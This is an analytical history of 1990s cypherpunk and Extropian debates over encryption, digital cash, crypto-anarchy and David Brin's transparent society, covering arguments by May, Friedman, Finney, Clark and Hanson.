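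Take toy values of n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose Alice picks m = 5 and r = 2. She multiplies 5 by 2^3 to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the bank the remainder, 7. The bank computes 7^7 and returns its remainder, 28, which she divides by r to get 14. The shop cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, matching m. The bank has seen 7 and 28 during the withdrawal, and 5 and 14 during the deposit. Some value of r would connect any withdrawal to any deposit, so the bank could not match them even with unlimited computing power. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, require serial numbers to follow a set format so that nobody can choose a signature first and work backwards, and use a different key for each denomination.

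The bank still knows how much Alice withdrew, how much the shop deposited, and the shop's total takings. An unusual amount or a quick deposit might reveal that Alice paid the shop. Chaum's system hid the buyer from the bank much better than it hid the seller, which matters for the claim that digital cash would defeat tax collection.

### The arithmetic of keys

An attacker who knows no flaw in a single-key cipher has to try the keys one by one. The American government's standard cipher, DES, had a 56-bit key, and PGP used 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 72 extra bits multiply it by 2^72, or about 4.7 × 10^21. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine to find a DES key in 56 hours. At the same rate a 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^19 years, roughly two billion times the age of the universe. For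 the user, the longer key adds nine bytes and almost no computing time.

A popular claim was that a little more work for the user means millions of times more work for the attacker. This is too modest for single-key ciphers, since 20 extra bits already multiply the search by more than a million. RSA keys need a separate calculation because the attacker tries to split a large number into its two prime factors, and the known methods for doing that are much faster than trying every key. Doubling an RSA key from 512 to 1,024 bits makes decryption about eight times slower for the user. It makes the attacker's work about seven million times longer, by the usual estimate for the best factoring method of the 1990s. So the claim holds for RSA too, as long as nobody finds a much better factoring method.

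May went further and wrote that strong encryption could not "be broken with all the computing power in the universe". The claim is fair for a brute-force search through 128-bit keys, but nobody has proved it for RSA. Also in 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, if anyone built one, could quickly factor the large numbers RSA relies on.

Friedman was more careful, warning in 1996 that most encryption schemes were not provably secure and that an enemy could record messages and decrypt them later with better computers. If computers double in speed every 18 months, waiting ten years is equivalent to shortening the key by about seven bits, which seriously weakens a 56-bit key but barely affects a 128-bit one.

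The arithmetic also applies only if the attacker has to guess the key. PGP stored a user's secret key on disk, protected by a passphrase. If the passphrase was eight random lower-case letters, someone who copied the file would have about 209 billion possibilities to try, fewer than for the 40-bit export keys that the cypherpunks ridiculed. Friedman's own example was a burglar who finds the paper on which the user has written down the key.

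### May's argument for crypto-anarchy

May saw private messages as a means to a political end. In *The Cyphernomicon*, a long guide to the cypherpunks' ideas, May (1994) argued that people who cannot trace each other can deal only voluntarily, since either party can leave at any time, and that "threats of force will fail" for governments and everyone else. He listed "avoiding taxation" among the group's core values, but noted that some members would disagree.

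May supported this with a simple model of a network as a set of computers and the links between them. If a government demands the ability to read every link but leaves people's own computers alone, they can encrypt their messages before sending them, and the rule achieves nothing. If one country controls both the links and the computers, its citizens can route their messages through another country. He concluded that only a police state with control over nearly every computer and connection, including foreign ones, could prevent untraceable trade, and that there was "nothing in the middle" between surveillance and freedom.

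Like Brin's two cities, this leaves out a lot of middle ground. A government can survive some hidden trade as long as most people pay most of their taxes, and most people are neither skilled in encryption nor eager to risk prison. May conceded much of this. He did not expect people to move their lives online on a large scale for at least the next few decades, and he predicted that states would lose power and have to change how they collected taxes, which is well short of collapse.

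Friedman, who said he had taken these ideas from May after May had taken some from him, made the tax argument more precise. The state can tax people who earn money online but spend it on groceries, because it can see the spending, and people who earn an office salary but spend it online, because it can see the income. Only money both earned and spent online escapes tax, and it can buy only what can be delivered online, such as software, films and advice. An audience member pointed out that a company like IBM, with physical offices and staff, would still pay tax on its sales. Friedman agreed, but said that the customer's income would remain hidden.

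Untraceable traders also need a way to enforce agreements without courts. Friedman proposed that both sides sign a contract naming a private arbitrator. If the loser refused to pay, the winner could publish the contract and the arbitrator's signed verdict, and any computer could check within seconds that the loser had cheated. Newcomers with no reputation to lose would leave a deposit with the arbitrator. Another listener objected that at least two well-regarded online casinos in the Caribbean had suddenly vanished with their customers' money. Friedman replied that a workable system only has to keep fraud tolerably low. But an anonymous trader with a good reputation can always use it to commit one large theft, and the victims cannot find him afterwards.

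May called digital money "probably the weakest link" in 1994, and he was right. Many cypherpunks themselves found an experimental version, Magic Money, too awkward to use. By 2001 Friedman's audience could refer to a long string of failed digital cash companies, and he regretted that an American bank's trial of Chaum's system had come to nothing. He pointed out that one country with trusted banks could supply the whole world with anonymous money, so stopping it would require every country to act. Yet the tax base has held up, and governments in rich countries still collect about a third of national income, much as they did when May was writing.

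### Finney's more modest motives

In November 1997 Lee Daniel Crocker told the Extropians that he thought people who put great value on hiding information about themselves were strange. Finney answered that many cypherpunks had practical reasons, not "some kind of privacy fetish". The first was the fear that something like Chaum's dossier society would arrive and almost all privacy would disappear without encryption.

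The second reason was to reduce coercion. Finney's example was the minimum wage, which a government would struggle to enforce if an employer and a worker knew each other only by pseudonyms and used anonymous cash. He mentioned that "some libertarians predict" the state will collapse from lost taxes, but he did not make that prediction himself.

Peterson, who thought Brin's book unfair to the cypherpunks, described a similar motive in her review. She wrote that engineers try to repair broken systems, and since they had little hope of repairing the laws in Washington, they worked on privacy so that bad laws would matter less.

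Finney's first reason does not depend on May's forecast, because a person can want to keep a bookseller and a bank from pooling their records whether or not the state ever runs short of money. The minimum wage example is closer to May's argument. Like the tax argument, it applies to a programmer at a keyboard but not to a waiter.

### Criminals and terrorists

May acknowledged that criminals would also use these tools. He wrote that untraceable cash would help people arrange contract killings, because the buyer's greatest risk was meeting an undercover policeman, and he complained that people were unwilling to think such consequences through. He also expected more espionage and money laundering. Yet he mocked officials for constantly citing terrorists and child pornographers as a reason to restrict encryption, and called these groups the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse".

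May answered that free speech includes the right to speak in a language that neighbors and rulers cannot understand, even if the police then fail to catch some criminals. He also noted that governments had killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and he found it hard to imagine that contract killers would ever come close. He cited a report from Zimmermann that the opposition in Burma was using PGP on laptops in the jungle.

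May's comparison has two gaps. He counts every state killing in favor of encryption without showing how many of those killings it would have prevented, and Stalin's police could find most of his victims at home. He also assumes that private killers will keep killing only a few people at a time. This was reasonable for hired gunmen, but he did not consider a small group with a weapon that could kill millions, although terrorists were on his list.

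His last answer was that the question hardly mattered. "I don't think we have much of a choice," he wrote about crypto-anarchy, so he preferred to look on the bright side. This answer makes the moral argument almost unnecessary, but it depends on the forecast that crypto-anarchy is hard to avoid. Friedman offered a political reason for believing the forecast. Restrictions on encryption would hurt online commerce at once, while the tax losses from unrestricted encryption were 10 or 20 years away, and no president would accept the immediate harm to spare a successor the later losses. He thought this explained why the Clipper chip had failed even though the NSA and the FBI, which plan further ahead, had wanted it.

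Friedman took the murder problem more seriously than May did. He described a firm of assassins that would use digital signatures to prove its identity and build a brand name, and he accepted that weakening the state would have bad consequences like this. He suggested, as a partial remedy, that people with dangerous enemies could work online under a pseudonym, since nobody can physically attack someone over a telephone line.

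### The watched keyboard

All three tools protect information after it leaves the user's computer, but not while the user is typing it. In *Future Imperfect*, Friedman supposed that cameras might one day be the size of a mosquito. If one on the wall records every keystroke, he wrote, strong encryption does no good. The watcher reads the message before the program encrypts it, and probably gets the passphrase as well, so lengthening the key from 56 bits to 128 doesn't help.

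Friedman suggested typing under a hood or, eventually, linking the brain directly to the computer. He saw a serious problem only if cameras could get inside the house. Finney expected insect-sized cameras to arrive later than street cameras and thought countermeasures might be available by then.

Police in the 1990s could already get around encryption with hidden devices. American courts authorized 976 wiretaps for the police in 1993, of which 55 were hidden microphones, which encryption does not affect, according to figures from Robin Hanson that Friedman quoted in 1996. In 1999 FBI agents secretly installed a recording device on the computer of Nicodemo Scarfo, the son of a Philadelphia Mafia boss, and captured his PGP passphrase as he typed it.

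But agents had to break into Scarfo's office to do this, and they could not break into a million offices. Friedman warned in his talk that speech-recognition software would soon make it cheap to tap a million telephones at once, because computers could search the conversations for suspicious words and call in a human listener only when they found some. Encryption prevents this bulk listening, even if it cannot protect someone the police have already singled out. It would no longer prevent it if cameras covered every desk.

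### Private online, watched offline

In the 2001 talk, Friedman predicted that over the next 30 years people would deal with each other online through voluntary institutions that the state could neither see nor tax, while the physical world would "still belong to the state". The state would be somewhat weaker there, since people whose jobs and friends were online could move abroad to escape a tax and lose little. A year later he added that cameras might make everything about people's physical lives public, while their online lives stayed private because they alone controlled the link between the two. How free such a world would be depends on how much of life happens online. Friedman thought it would be very public if people went on living mostly as they do now, and very private if virtual reality took over everything except keeping the body alive.

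Hanson's *Privacy and Policy* had started from a similar picture, credited to the computer scientist Mark Miller, of much less privacy in some parts of life and much more in others. Hanson did not believe the private part could undermine the watched part. When Finney (2001), in *George Orwell marries Ayn Rand*, asked the Extropians whether nearly total control in the street could coexist with almost none online, Hanson (2001) answered that the cypherpunk plan to escape taxes would not work. As Finney summarized his reasons, information leaks between a person's two identities in many small ways, and anonymous communication needs physical equipment, which a government can restrict. This is the problem of the watched keyboard on a larger scale, and it counts against May's model of links and computers, in which he took for granted that people could keep a computer to themselves.

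Finney largely gave way. He no longer saw a path from online anonymity to "a cypherpunk-style collapse of governments". The cameras would stay, but encryption could still protect free discussion, which he thought no unpopular government could survive. After hearing the arguments, the majority would decide what the police used the cameras for, including whether to pursue prostitution and drug use, so people with unpopular habits would still be exposed whenever they left the house.

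## Brin, Finney and Clark on the Extropians list, December 1996

Finney quarreled with Brin on the Extropians list five years before accepting that the cameras would stay. The quarrel began on 5 December 1996 in an unrelated discussion of Greenpeace, after a member mentioned a new Brin novel in which a religion seeks redemption by giving up intelligence. Finney wondered whether Brin would soon recommend this in earnest. He said that Brin had written about a society hostile to privacy in *Earth* and was now, in *Wired*, "seriously proposing that privacy is evil" and wanted to restructure society to prevent it. Finney added that they had exchanged letters on the subject two years earlier and that neither had changed the other's mind.

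Hanson drew Brin into the discussion on 9 December with *Brin on Privacy* (Hanson, 1996), which quoted Finney's charge, defended Brin's forecast and asked why Brin treated some choices as open and others as closed. Brin replied ninety minutes later. He credited Hanson with trying to paraphrase him accurately and accused Finney of caricature. He wrote that he loved his own privacy but thought its decay was inevitable. Armor would then be useless, he argued, and he would rather have "a light saber". He also thought Finney was inconsistent, because Finney supported freedom of information laws, which deny secrecy to officials, but would, Brin assumed, defend the secrecy of company directors. Finney did not respond to this point.

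### The disputed draft

That evening Finney explained that he had formed his view of Brin from their letters and from a draft of the book that Brin had shared with him. He did not have permission to quote the draft, so he paraphrased three passages:

- People cannot have both privacy and freedom, and their efforts to keep privacy will end up costing them their freedom.
- The Clipper chip dispute has a "Third Option". The government should not have a monopoly on eavesdropping, but individuals and companies should not be able to send scrambled messages either. If the average person cannot read a message, the law should forbid it.
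- Brin has a personal interest in the matter, because encryption makes it easier to copy books without paying for them.

Finney was content to wait and see whether Brin's forecast came true, but he objected to Brin's advocacy because a campaign against encryption threatened his own freedom to use it.

Brin rejected the first paraphrase, writing that he had said "no such thing". He called privacy a benefit of freedom and accountability the basis of freedom, and later used much the same words in the book. Yet the book's subtitle is *Will Technology Force Us to Choose Between Privacy and Freedom?* In the first chapter, Brin called the subtitle "intentionally provocative" and said he thought people could avoid the choice. Either the draft was blunter than the book, or Finney mistook a question Brin raised in it for his conclusion.

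Brin's response to the second paraphrase was less clear. He quoted the passage about forbidding unreadable messages without denying it. He wrote that the near-universal enthusiasm for secrecy had "provoked me to offer a 3rd choice", and complained that no cypherpunk would admit that mutual transparency was a possible solution. On 12 December Sullivan wrote that something was "definitely wrong" if Brin wanted to ban cryptography, but doubted that he did. Four days later Brin told another member, "I have never said that I'd ban encryption".

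Only the draft could settle this. Brin did not deny the paraphrase when he first saw it, which is some evidence that he had at least tried out the idea. Finney reported that Brin went on in the draft to question whether it was practical. Some list members continued to remember Brin as the man who wanted to ban cryptography.

By mid-December Brin expected encryption to fade for social reasons, except for necessary uses such as electronic cash. When a member asked how he would stop people from encrypting, Brin answered that almost everyone would give it up once others thought it "rude and shameful and silly" and had caught enough people doing it. In *Brin on Privacy*, Clark (1996) replied that Brin was assuming "by some black magic" that people could tell who was using cryptography. Clark's reply was too confident, because PGP labels its messages in plain text, so anyone who sees one knows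 that the sender is hiding something. Clark would have needed a program like Machado's Stego to escape notice.

### One example from history

In his first post, Brin had challenged the cypherpunks to name one case where freedom grew through "selling masks and chadors to the poor". He promised to show that whenever freedom had increased, ordinary people had become better able to see what the powerful were doing. He put the score at zero percent for masks and 100 percent for transparency.

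John K. Clark, a crypto-anarchy enthusiast who enjoyed arguing, answered first. On 10 December, in *brin on privacy*, Clark (1996) asked about the people who sold false identity cards to Jews in Nazi Germany. Two days later Finney used the same history to argue that a loss of privacy had led to a loss of freedom, since the Nazis had first identified the Jews and then exterminated them. He admitted that Brin had asked for something slightly different, but thought this was an equally good reason to keep one's privacy.

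Finney's second example was people moving from small towns, where everyone knows their business, to cities, where they are anonymous and can live as they choose. Sullivan had made the same point eight hours earlier, adding that small towns have a reputation as "hell for deviants". Finney conceded that this happened one person at a time and was not the kind of historical advance Brin had in mind, but he thought millions of such moves added up to a great deal of freedom.

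Finney also mentioned letters from Burmese dissidents and other resistance groups, who wrote that privacy technology had saved many lives, and said he and his colleagues often discussed the letters at work. He was in a good position to see them, since Zimmermann had set out that year to hire him as the first employee of the new PGP company, according to Finney's New York Times obituary.

Finney considered the American Revolution his best case. The colonists had lived far from British control and grown used to being left alone, and they fought when Britain tried to reassert its rule. He cited their rattlesnake flag with its motto "don't tread on me". He granted that suspicion of government had also played a part, and that in history one variable never changes while the others stay fixed.

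Brin answered within hours. He dismissed the first part of Finney's argument as "vague generalities" and demanded to know when and where hiding had added to freedom. He said that hiding from a total tyranny was "not relevant" to the challenge. He said he would join the cypherpunks and use every secret technique available if tyranny came, but he asked Finney to name a resistance movement that had succeeded without outside help. Brin said he could name one himself, but did not. He cited the American Revolution in support of his own position, describing it as a revolt that set up the first system to expose the powerful to view. He also listed free societies with little personal secrecy, including ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and modern Scandinavia, where citizens can look up a lot about their neighbors.

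### Which examples meet the challenge

False papers meet Brin's challenge as he first worded it, because someone sold a mask to people who badly needed one, and it kept some of them alive and out of the camps. American slavery provides an even closer example, though neither Clark nor Finney mentioned it. In 1838 Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland by dressing as a sailor and carrying papers borrowed from a free black seaman. He became a leading campaigner against slavery and kept his method secret for decades so that slaveholders would not learn from it.

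The other examples are weaker. People who moved to cities gained freedom, but they also gained wages and distance from their families, so it is hard to say how much of the freedom came from anonymity. In Burma, encryption may well have saved lives, but the army ruled until 2011 and seized power again in 2021. The colonists were out of London's sight, but most lived in small communities where neighbors knew a great deal about them.

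Finney could have made more of the Revolution by citing Thomas Paine, who published *Common Sense*, its most influential pamphlet, anonymously in January 1776. Brin's use of the Revolution also has a problem, because the Constitutional Convention of 1787, which designed the American system of accountability, met behind closed doors, and its members agreed not to reveal what anyone had said.

Brin made his test harder to meet as the argument went on. On 9 December he would accept any increase in freedom, but by 13 December he wanted the names of free societies and had excluded people living under total tyranny, who have the most reason to hide. In February 1997 he told Stentz that nobody could name a case in which masks had increased "a society's overall freedom". The cases of Douglass and the Jews with false papers meet the first version of the test but probably not the last.

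The original wording also favored transparency. Brin required secrecy to have caused a gain in freedom, but transparency only had to have risen at the same time. Privacy would do well by that looser standard too, since Brin wrote that it "will certainly rise to some extent" after people throw off a tyranny. Finney noticed that the evidence was biased as well, because people who hide successfully do not attract historians' attention. A legally required chador is also a poor example of privacy, because the woman has no say in whether to wear it.

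Brin's claim of 100 percent also needed better support than he gave it. He had told Hanson on 10 December that no government of a mass society had ever known as much about its people as the American government did, and that no such people had ever been as free. He concluded that limiting what a government knows has no connection with freedom. Clark replied that the Soviet state had known much more, because it employed everyone, ran the shops, and could learn the rest "with a rubber hose". If Clark was right, the government that knew the most about its people ruled one of the least free countries. This fits Brin's view that citizens must be able to see what officials do, but casts doubt on his view that what officials know about citizens makes no difference. Hanson added that if personal secrecy was unrelated to freedom, Brin had no grounds for calling secrecy a threat.

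It was still reasonable to ask for evidence about whole societies from people who predicted that encryption would transform them. Brin compared crypto-anarchy to a medical treatment that had never cured a patient, and nobody on the list named a society where it had worked. Finney, however, could defend encryption without claiming that it would transform society. If it protects some people from persecution and does not make others less free, that is enough reason to allow it.

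Burkhead (1996), in *Brin on Privacy*, had no use for encryption and accepted that no mask had ever stopped "big guys with swords" from taking over, but he asked Brin whether anything else had. His own answer was culture. He argued that George Washington could have been king but refused because he lived among people who despised kings. Brin's book similarly credits American freedom partly to a popular habit of suspecting authority. On that account, being able to see what rulers do helps only where people already object to being ruled.

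### Control over information and accountability

The argument about history reflected a disagreement over what privacy is. Finney defined privacy as control over information about himself and freedom as control over his own actions, so he saw privacy as "the extension of my own freedom" into the world of information. On this definition, taking away his encryption directly takes away some of his freedom, whatever the effect on governments.

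Brin argued that privacy differs from freedom because one person's freedom usually adds to another's, while one person's privacy may be another's "unaccountability". He listed five dangerous centers of power (governments, wealthy oligarchs, criminals, religions and the technical elite) and complained that Finney talked only about governments. He added that Finney might one day be rich and powerful, and that other people would then want to know what he was planning.

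Finney's definition covers both control over what he reveals and control over information that others hold about him. Encryption gives him the first kind without interfering with anyone else's actions. But information about him is often also information about someone else. If he sells a neighbor a bad car, the neighbor has a record of the sale and may want to tell others about it. A right to control that record would limit the neighbor's freedom of speech. Because Finney's tools give him only the first kind of control, his position is easier to defend than his definition.

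Brin's contrast is too sharp, because people's freedoms conflict as well. A factory owner's freedom to dump waste in a river reduces the freedom of people who swim there, but nobody distrusts freedom for that reason. Societies decide which actions harm others, and could decide which secrets do in the same way. Brin began to draw that line in his post of 16 December to the member who had asked about encryption, where he defined strong privacy as concealing what others "might have some reasonable desire to see". He admitted that free citizens would argue about the boundary. Clark wanted each person to draw the line for himself, which would let a corrupt director keep his accounts secret. But if a majority draws it, an unpopular minority may be left without the secrecy that protects it.

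Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, thought both sides were right. He wrote that freedom grows as citizens learn more about officials and shrinks as officials learn more about citizens. He therefore wanted cryptography to stay legal and every official to live under continuous video surveillance, with the tapes open to everyone. This would satisfy anyone who feared only the government. Clark came close to fearing only the government. He wrote that corporate wrongdoing was mere mischief compared with the crimes of states, because companies "don't build huge death camps". But the chemical company IG Farben used prisoners from Auschwitz to build a factory nearby, and a camp opened beside the site to house them.

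Brin worried mainly that powerful private interests would make better use of encryption than ordinary people could. Brin (1996), in *concluding remarks*, described some 500 men who voted one another onto the boards of the big American corporations. He wrote that any law or program that helped an ordinary person keep a secret would be "10 times as effective in their hands". He gave no basis for the number, and large organizations may benefit less from encryption than individuals do, because they have to share their secrets with many employees, any of whom may leak them. Earlier that day, Brin himself had argued that the powerful depend on "flunkies" who can blow the whistle. Clark had also argued that big conspiracies work badly, because few of their members know the whole plan, and that governments would lose to "millions of small but efficient conspiracies".

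### The secret ballot

Brin had written that freedom would die without accountability. Clark replied in one sentence that he assumed Brin also opposed the secret ballot.

The secret ballot was a stronger objection than Clark made it seem. Britain adopted it in 1872, after long complaints that landlords and employers punished tenants and workers who voted the wrong way. It therefore comes closer than any of Finney's examples to what Brin had asked for, a case in which hiding the poor from the powerful made a whole society freer. It also shows that secrecy and accountability can support each other. Voters can dismiss a government more safely when it can't find out who voted against it, while anyone may watch the count.

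In the discussion, Brin came closest to an answer on 13 December, when he mentioned that Athens in its golden age had a democracy "without even the secret ballot". Athenians voted by a show of hands in their assembly, but their juries voted in secret, at least by the fourth century BC. Those juries tried politicians as well as thieves, so Athens concealed the votes of the people who held its leaders to account.

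John Stuart Mill made a serious case for open voting in the nineteenth century, arguing that because a vote affects everyone, people should cast it under the eye and criticism of the public. Modern democracies use secret ballots instead, largely because open voting invites bribery and intimidation. Lever (2012), a political theorist who also rejects Mill's argument, goes further and treats privacy as part of democracy itself, as well as a means of protecting it. This is close to Finney's view of privacy and freedom.

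Hastings, a list member who found merit in Brin's ideas, accepted that the secret ballot would disappear in a transparent society but doubted that anyone would need it, because people would have become more tolerant. Clark answered that people did not need elections either. Hastings then predicted a "pure democracy" without representatives, which Clark called a nightmare. Hastings's defense works only if the tolerance comes first, because voters who give up secrecy while their neighbors are still intolerant risk retaliation for their votes.

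Brin did accept one kind of anonymity for the weak. In his post about shaming people who encrypt, he wrote that society should encourage anonymous whistle-blowing, and joked that this sounded odd from someone with his reputation. He explained that he was a pragmatist who valued accountability for its results. A pragmatist could defend the secret ballot for the same reason, and if Brin had done so, he would have given up the zero in his score but kept most of his theory.

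### Permission and the battering ram

Clark's other main argument was that rulers would never accept a transparent society, so whatever virtues it had were irrelevant. Brin himself had given the reason: every tyranny depends on keeping outsiders from seeing what its leaders do. Crypto-anarchy, by contrast, "can be implemented", Clark argued, without the government's permission.

Clark supported this by arguing that a government unable to keep out hundreds of tons of cocaine had no hope of stopping a program that anyone can copy for free and hide easily. Yet American prisons in 1996 held a great many people convicted of drug offenses, which shows that a law can make an activity dangerous even when it fails to stop it.

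Brin had already told Hanson that if citizens could not watch the powerful, it would not matter "an iota" whether they all had PGP, because police with a battering ram could defeat it. In a message of 15 December, which Clark quoted, Brin wrote that the secret police would turn a dissident's correspondents into informers, infiltrate his group, obtain his keys and break down his door. Before killing him, they would persuade him to help trap his friends.

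On 16 December Clark (1996) replied in *Brin on privacy* that he could exchange messages, money and even contracts with people who did not know his name or location and so could not betray him. Brin called this profoundly naive and wrote that the KGB "would have you in minutes". Both exaggerated, Clark because a police state could watch the few people who used such tools, even though chained remailers did let people write to someone without learning who he was. Brin exaggerated how quickly the police would succeed, since secret police forces spent years hunting underground printers who had much cruder protection.

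Hanson gave the better reply to the battering-ram argument. He wrote that authoritarian governments differ greatly in how badly they treat people, and that the expense of crushing each person affects how many they crush. Friedman's later point about bulk wiretaps supports him, because encryption can make listening to everyone too expensive even though it can't save someone the police have already singled out.

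Clark also thought Brin's scenario began too late. He expected encryption to prevent a dictatorship long before anyone had to fight one, and admitted that he "honestly" did not know whether it could overthrow a Big Brother already in power. Brin answered that only "accountability-in-advance" could stop an elite from seizing control. By this stage they agreed that the priority was to prevent a police state, but disagreed about whether encryption or accountability would do so.

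Clark had an advantage on the question of permission. He pointed out that anyone could download PGP that afternoon, while nobody could put a camera in the President's office without the President's agreement. But rulers do not always act together. In 1974, for example, Congress strengthened the Freedom of Information Act over President Ford's veto. Brin proposed continuing in the same way, demanding a little more openness from officials every year and from companies whenever someone caught them misbehaving. This was slower than installing a program, but it had already produced results. Encryption also needed more consent than Clark acknowledged, because the tax evasion he hoped for required banks and merchants to accept untraceable money.

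Brin ended the exchange with Clark on 16 December by asking him to stay away until he could produce an example. Two days later, Clark predicted that the book would have "all the profundity of your average pop up book".

### Copyright

Finney's third paraphrase of the draft concerned Brin's income. By Finney's account, Brin had admitted that encryption would make piracy hard to prevent, which could hurt someone who lived by writing. Finney, a programmer, noted that he had the same interest. He admired Brin's admission, but it made him question Brin's arguments.

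Brin told Finney not to "trawl for motives". He complained that Finney had left out the rest of the passage, where Brin said that he would live off charity in the long run anyway and was confident that people would pay him for his ideas with or without copyright. An author's financial interest does not make his argument wrong, and Brin had disclosed his own. May also expected encryption to undermine copyright, and he welcomed the prospect. His *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which Clark posted in full on 18 December, described encryption as the wire clippers that would cut down "the barbed wire around intellectual property".

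When Finney described the published book to a cryptography mailing list in August 1998, he summarized Brin's argument fairly and no longer wrote that Brin thought privacy was evil. He could "understand the attractiveness" of laws that applied to everyone without exception, but he feared a dictatorship of the majority.

Two years later, in September 2000, Finney (2000) returned to Brin's motives in *Transparency and IP*. He reminded the Extropians of his old accusation and wrote that he did not know whether it had been right. By then the file-sharing service Napster had turned piracy from an abstract concern into a daily one, and science-fiction writers were discussing it at their business meetings. Finney thought novelists still had a few years before they needed to worry, because turning a printed book into a computer file meant taking it apart and scanning the pages. His own employer had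 done this for several years, exporting its encryption software as printed books because the export rules did not cover them.

Finney then asked whether transparency would protect copyright. In a truly transparent world, he argued, he should be able to look over Brin's shoulder as Brin typed his next novel, or open the files on Brin's computer. If Finney bought the book, his friends should be able to read it through a camera he wore. Finney suspected that Brin would say no to all of this, because he still believed that Brin's purpose was to save intellectual property.

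Private homes in Brin's open city resolve the first question, because a novelist could work there unobserved. But a reader could copy the novel at home just as privately, and street cameras would record neither of them. Copyright owners gain much more from seeing what people send one another. In May 2000 the band Metallica gave Napster a list of more than 300,000 users who had offered the band's songs. Metallica could compile the list because Napster let anyone see what its users were sharing. Encryption and anonymous remailers could have hidden such trades. The motive that Finney suspected therefore fits a ban on unreadable messages much better than it fits cameras that everyone can use, and Brin said he had never proposed such a ban.

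## Would the powerful agree to be watched? Objections of 1997 and 1998

In the late 1990s towns were putting cameras in their streets. Brin's open city also had cameras in police headquarters for the public to look through, which hardly anyone else proposed. In March 1997, three months after his quarrel with Finney and Clark, he presented the idea at the Conference on Computers, Freedom and Privacy in Burlingame, near San Francisco. In a newspaper column, *Freedom a noisy pursuit*, Trageser (1997) described him waving his arms at more than a hundred skeptics over lunch and telling them to send pictures from inside the police station to the internet. The audience grumbled when he praised suspicion of authority, and Trageser remarked that Brin, as a rich and famous novelist, was practically an authority himself.

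Over the next year and a half, readers of the manuscript, or of the book published in May 1998, asked how a country would get cameras into such places and whether the public would still have access to the pictures afterwards.

### Hanson's question about choices

Robin Hanson had raised the problem in December 1996. He accepted that cameras and databases would spread, but asked why Brin treated cameras in the street as inevitable and cameras in police stations as a choice. Brin called the question "opaque", but wrote that the powerful had a "window of opportunity" in which they might put up barriers that ordinary people could not match. Hanson then rephrased his question, saying Brin assumed that "they" would be able to watch "us" whatever anyone did, and that people could choose only whether to watch them back. Hanson agreed that people should watch them back if that were true. But if citizens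 could never see what the powerful did, and could still decide whether the powerful saw them, the obvious choice would be privacy. Since the recommendation depended so heavily on the assumption, Hanson wanted Brin to defend it, and promised to join his crusade if he could.

Brin answered that freedom had historically risen with the public's ability to deny officials secrecy. Hanson replied that he could not see what this correlation implied about the choices people now had.

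The window of opportunity is a reason to hurry, but it does not show that anyone can stop the powerful from putting up their barriers. If the rich and the police can evade privacy laws, as Brin argues, they can probably also evade laws against hiding what they do. Brin's point that people can test a right to look helps only a little, because a citizen can check that the camera in a police interview room works but not whether officers still use the unmonitored room next door.

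Hanson also objected to Brin's statistical reasoning. Brin had claimed that freedom nearly always went with people's ability to hold leaders accountable, while personal secrecy varied "almost at right angles to freedom". If so, Hanson wrote, Brin could not also object that secrecy threatened freedom by weakening accountability, because "the math just doesn't work". A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose freedom has a correlation of r with accountability and of zero with secrecy. The correlation between secrecy and accountability then cannot be further from zero than √(1 − r²). If r is 1, the limit is zero, and Hanson is right. If r is 0.9, the limit is about 0.44, so secrecy could still go with noticeably weaker accountability. But if secrecy weakens accountability and freedom is no lower overall, secrecy must be helping freedom in some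 other way, which is also a problem for Brin's argument.

Hanson suggested discussing "fish-bowl leaders", whose lives other people can watch. He thought most people would already put politicians in a fish-bowl, so the real dispute was about everyone else with power. He asked whether the business and religious leaders of ancient Athens or revolutionary America had lived in fish-bowls, which Brin's list of free societies did not show.

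Hanson thought most people on both sides might be satisfied if the law could expose leaders of every kind and leave everyone else alone. If the law couldn't make that distinction, he wondered how it could make the finer ones needed to let generals keep military secrets and trade negotiators hide their strategy. Yudkowsky had proposed the day before that governments should have no privacy "except for secret weapons and such". Hanson answered that the "and such" needed a lot of work, although a weaker position in international talks might be worth accepting.

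In November 1997, after reviewing a draft of the book, Hanson said its weakest part was the idea that "everyone is as suspect as governments". He said Brin opposed encryption for ordinary people essentially because Brin favored openness in government and saw no principled difference between the two. Hanson thought history gave much stronger reasons to worry about governments. Eleven months earlier, Brin had written to him that "conspiratorial aristocrats" had destroyed more freedom than bureaucrats ever had.

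Neither man supported his claim with figures. The mass killings of the twentieth century support Hanson's claim, since governments carried out most of them. But the East India Company ruled much of India with its own army, and American slaveholders were private citizens who relied on public courts and patrols. This history gives good reason to watch anyone who commands force or can call on it, a group that includes some companies but not most people.

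In his essay *Privacy and Policy*, Hanson suggested holding the privacy of the powerful constant and asking how much privacy "peons" should have. Exposing ordinary people then looks much less attractive, because it no longer reveals anything about their rulers. Brin would say that nobody can hold the privacy of the powerful constant, since a program that hides a clerk's messages also hides a director's.

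Hanson described how openness might spread without a law. If most people post their school grades, others will assume that anyone who doesn't had bad ones, so eventually even people with mediocre grades may post theirs. This pressure could also lead some powerful people to disclose information about themselves without surveillance, but it would have the least effect on those rich or secure enough not to care what strangers assume.

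### Wei Dai on partial transparency

On 5 November 1997, Damien Sullivan told the list that Brin preferred a surveillance society to an anonymous one. Wei Dai corrected the wording. He used "surveillance society" for a place where the government alone does the spying, and called a society transparent if all its members could spy on one another.

Dai then pointed out that Brin's society would not be completely transparent, because people would still have private thoughts. He imagined a cheap implant that let anyone read the wearer's memories and thoughts but not change them, and asked whether everyone should be forced to wear one. He did not answer directly, but he thought the world would be better if everyone wore one, because the implants would eliminate "all waste caused by people hiding information from each other". This waste would include locks, lawyers, and bargains that fail because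 each side suspects the other of lying.

He was less sure about Brin's version, in which people could still hide things at a higher cost. Suppose people keep 100 secrets at $10 each, or $1,000 in all, and cameras raise the cost to $30 each. If people give up 80 of the secrets, they spend $600 on the rest, and the waste falls. If they give up only 50, they spend $1,500, and the waste rises. Any money others spend on uncovering the remaining secrets adds to the waste. A society could become both more transparent and more wasteful, and people are least likely to give up the secrets that matter most to them.

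Dai's argument for the chips considers only the waste they would prevent. It leaves out that a person whose neighbors can read his mind loses the freedom to think anything they would punish. The benefit also depends on everyone wearing a chip, and a ruler who removed his would have more power over his subjects than any secret police has ever had.

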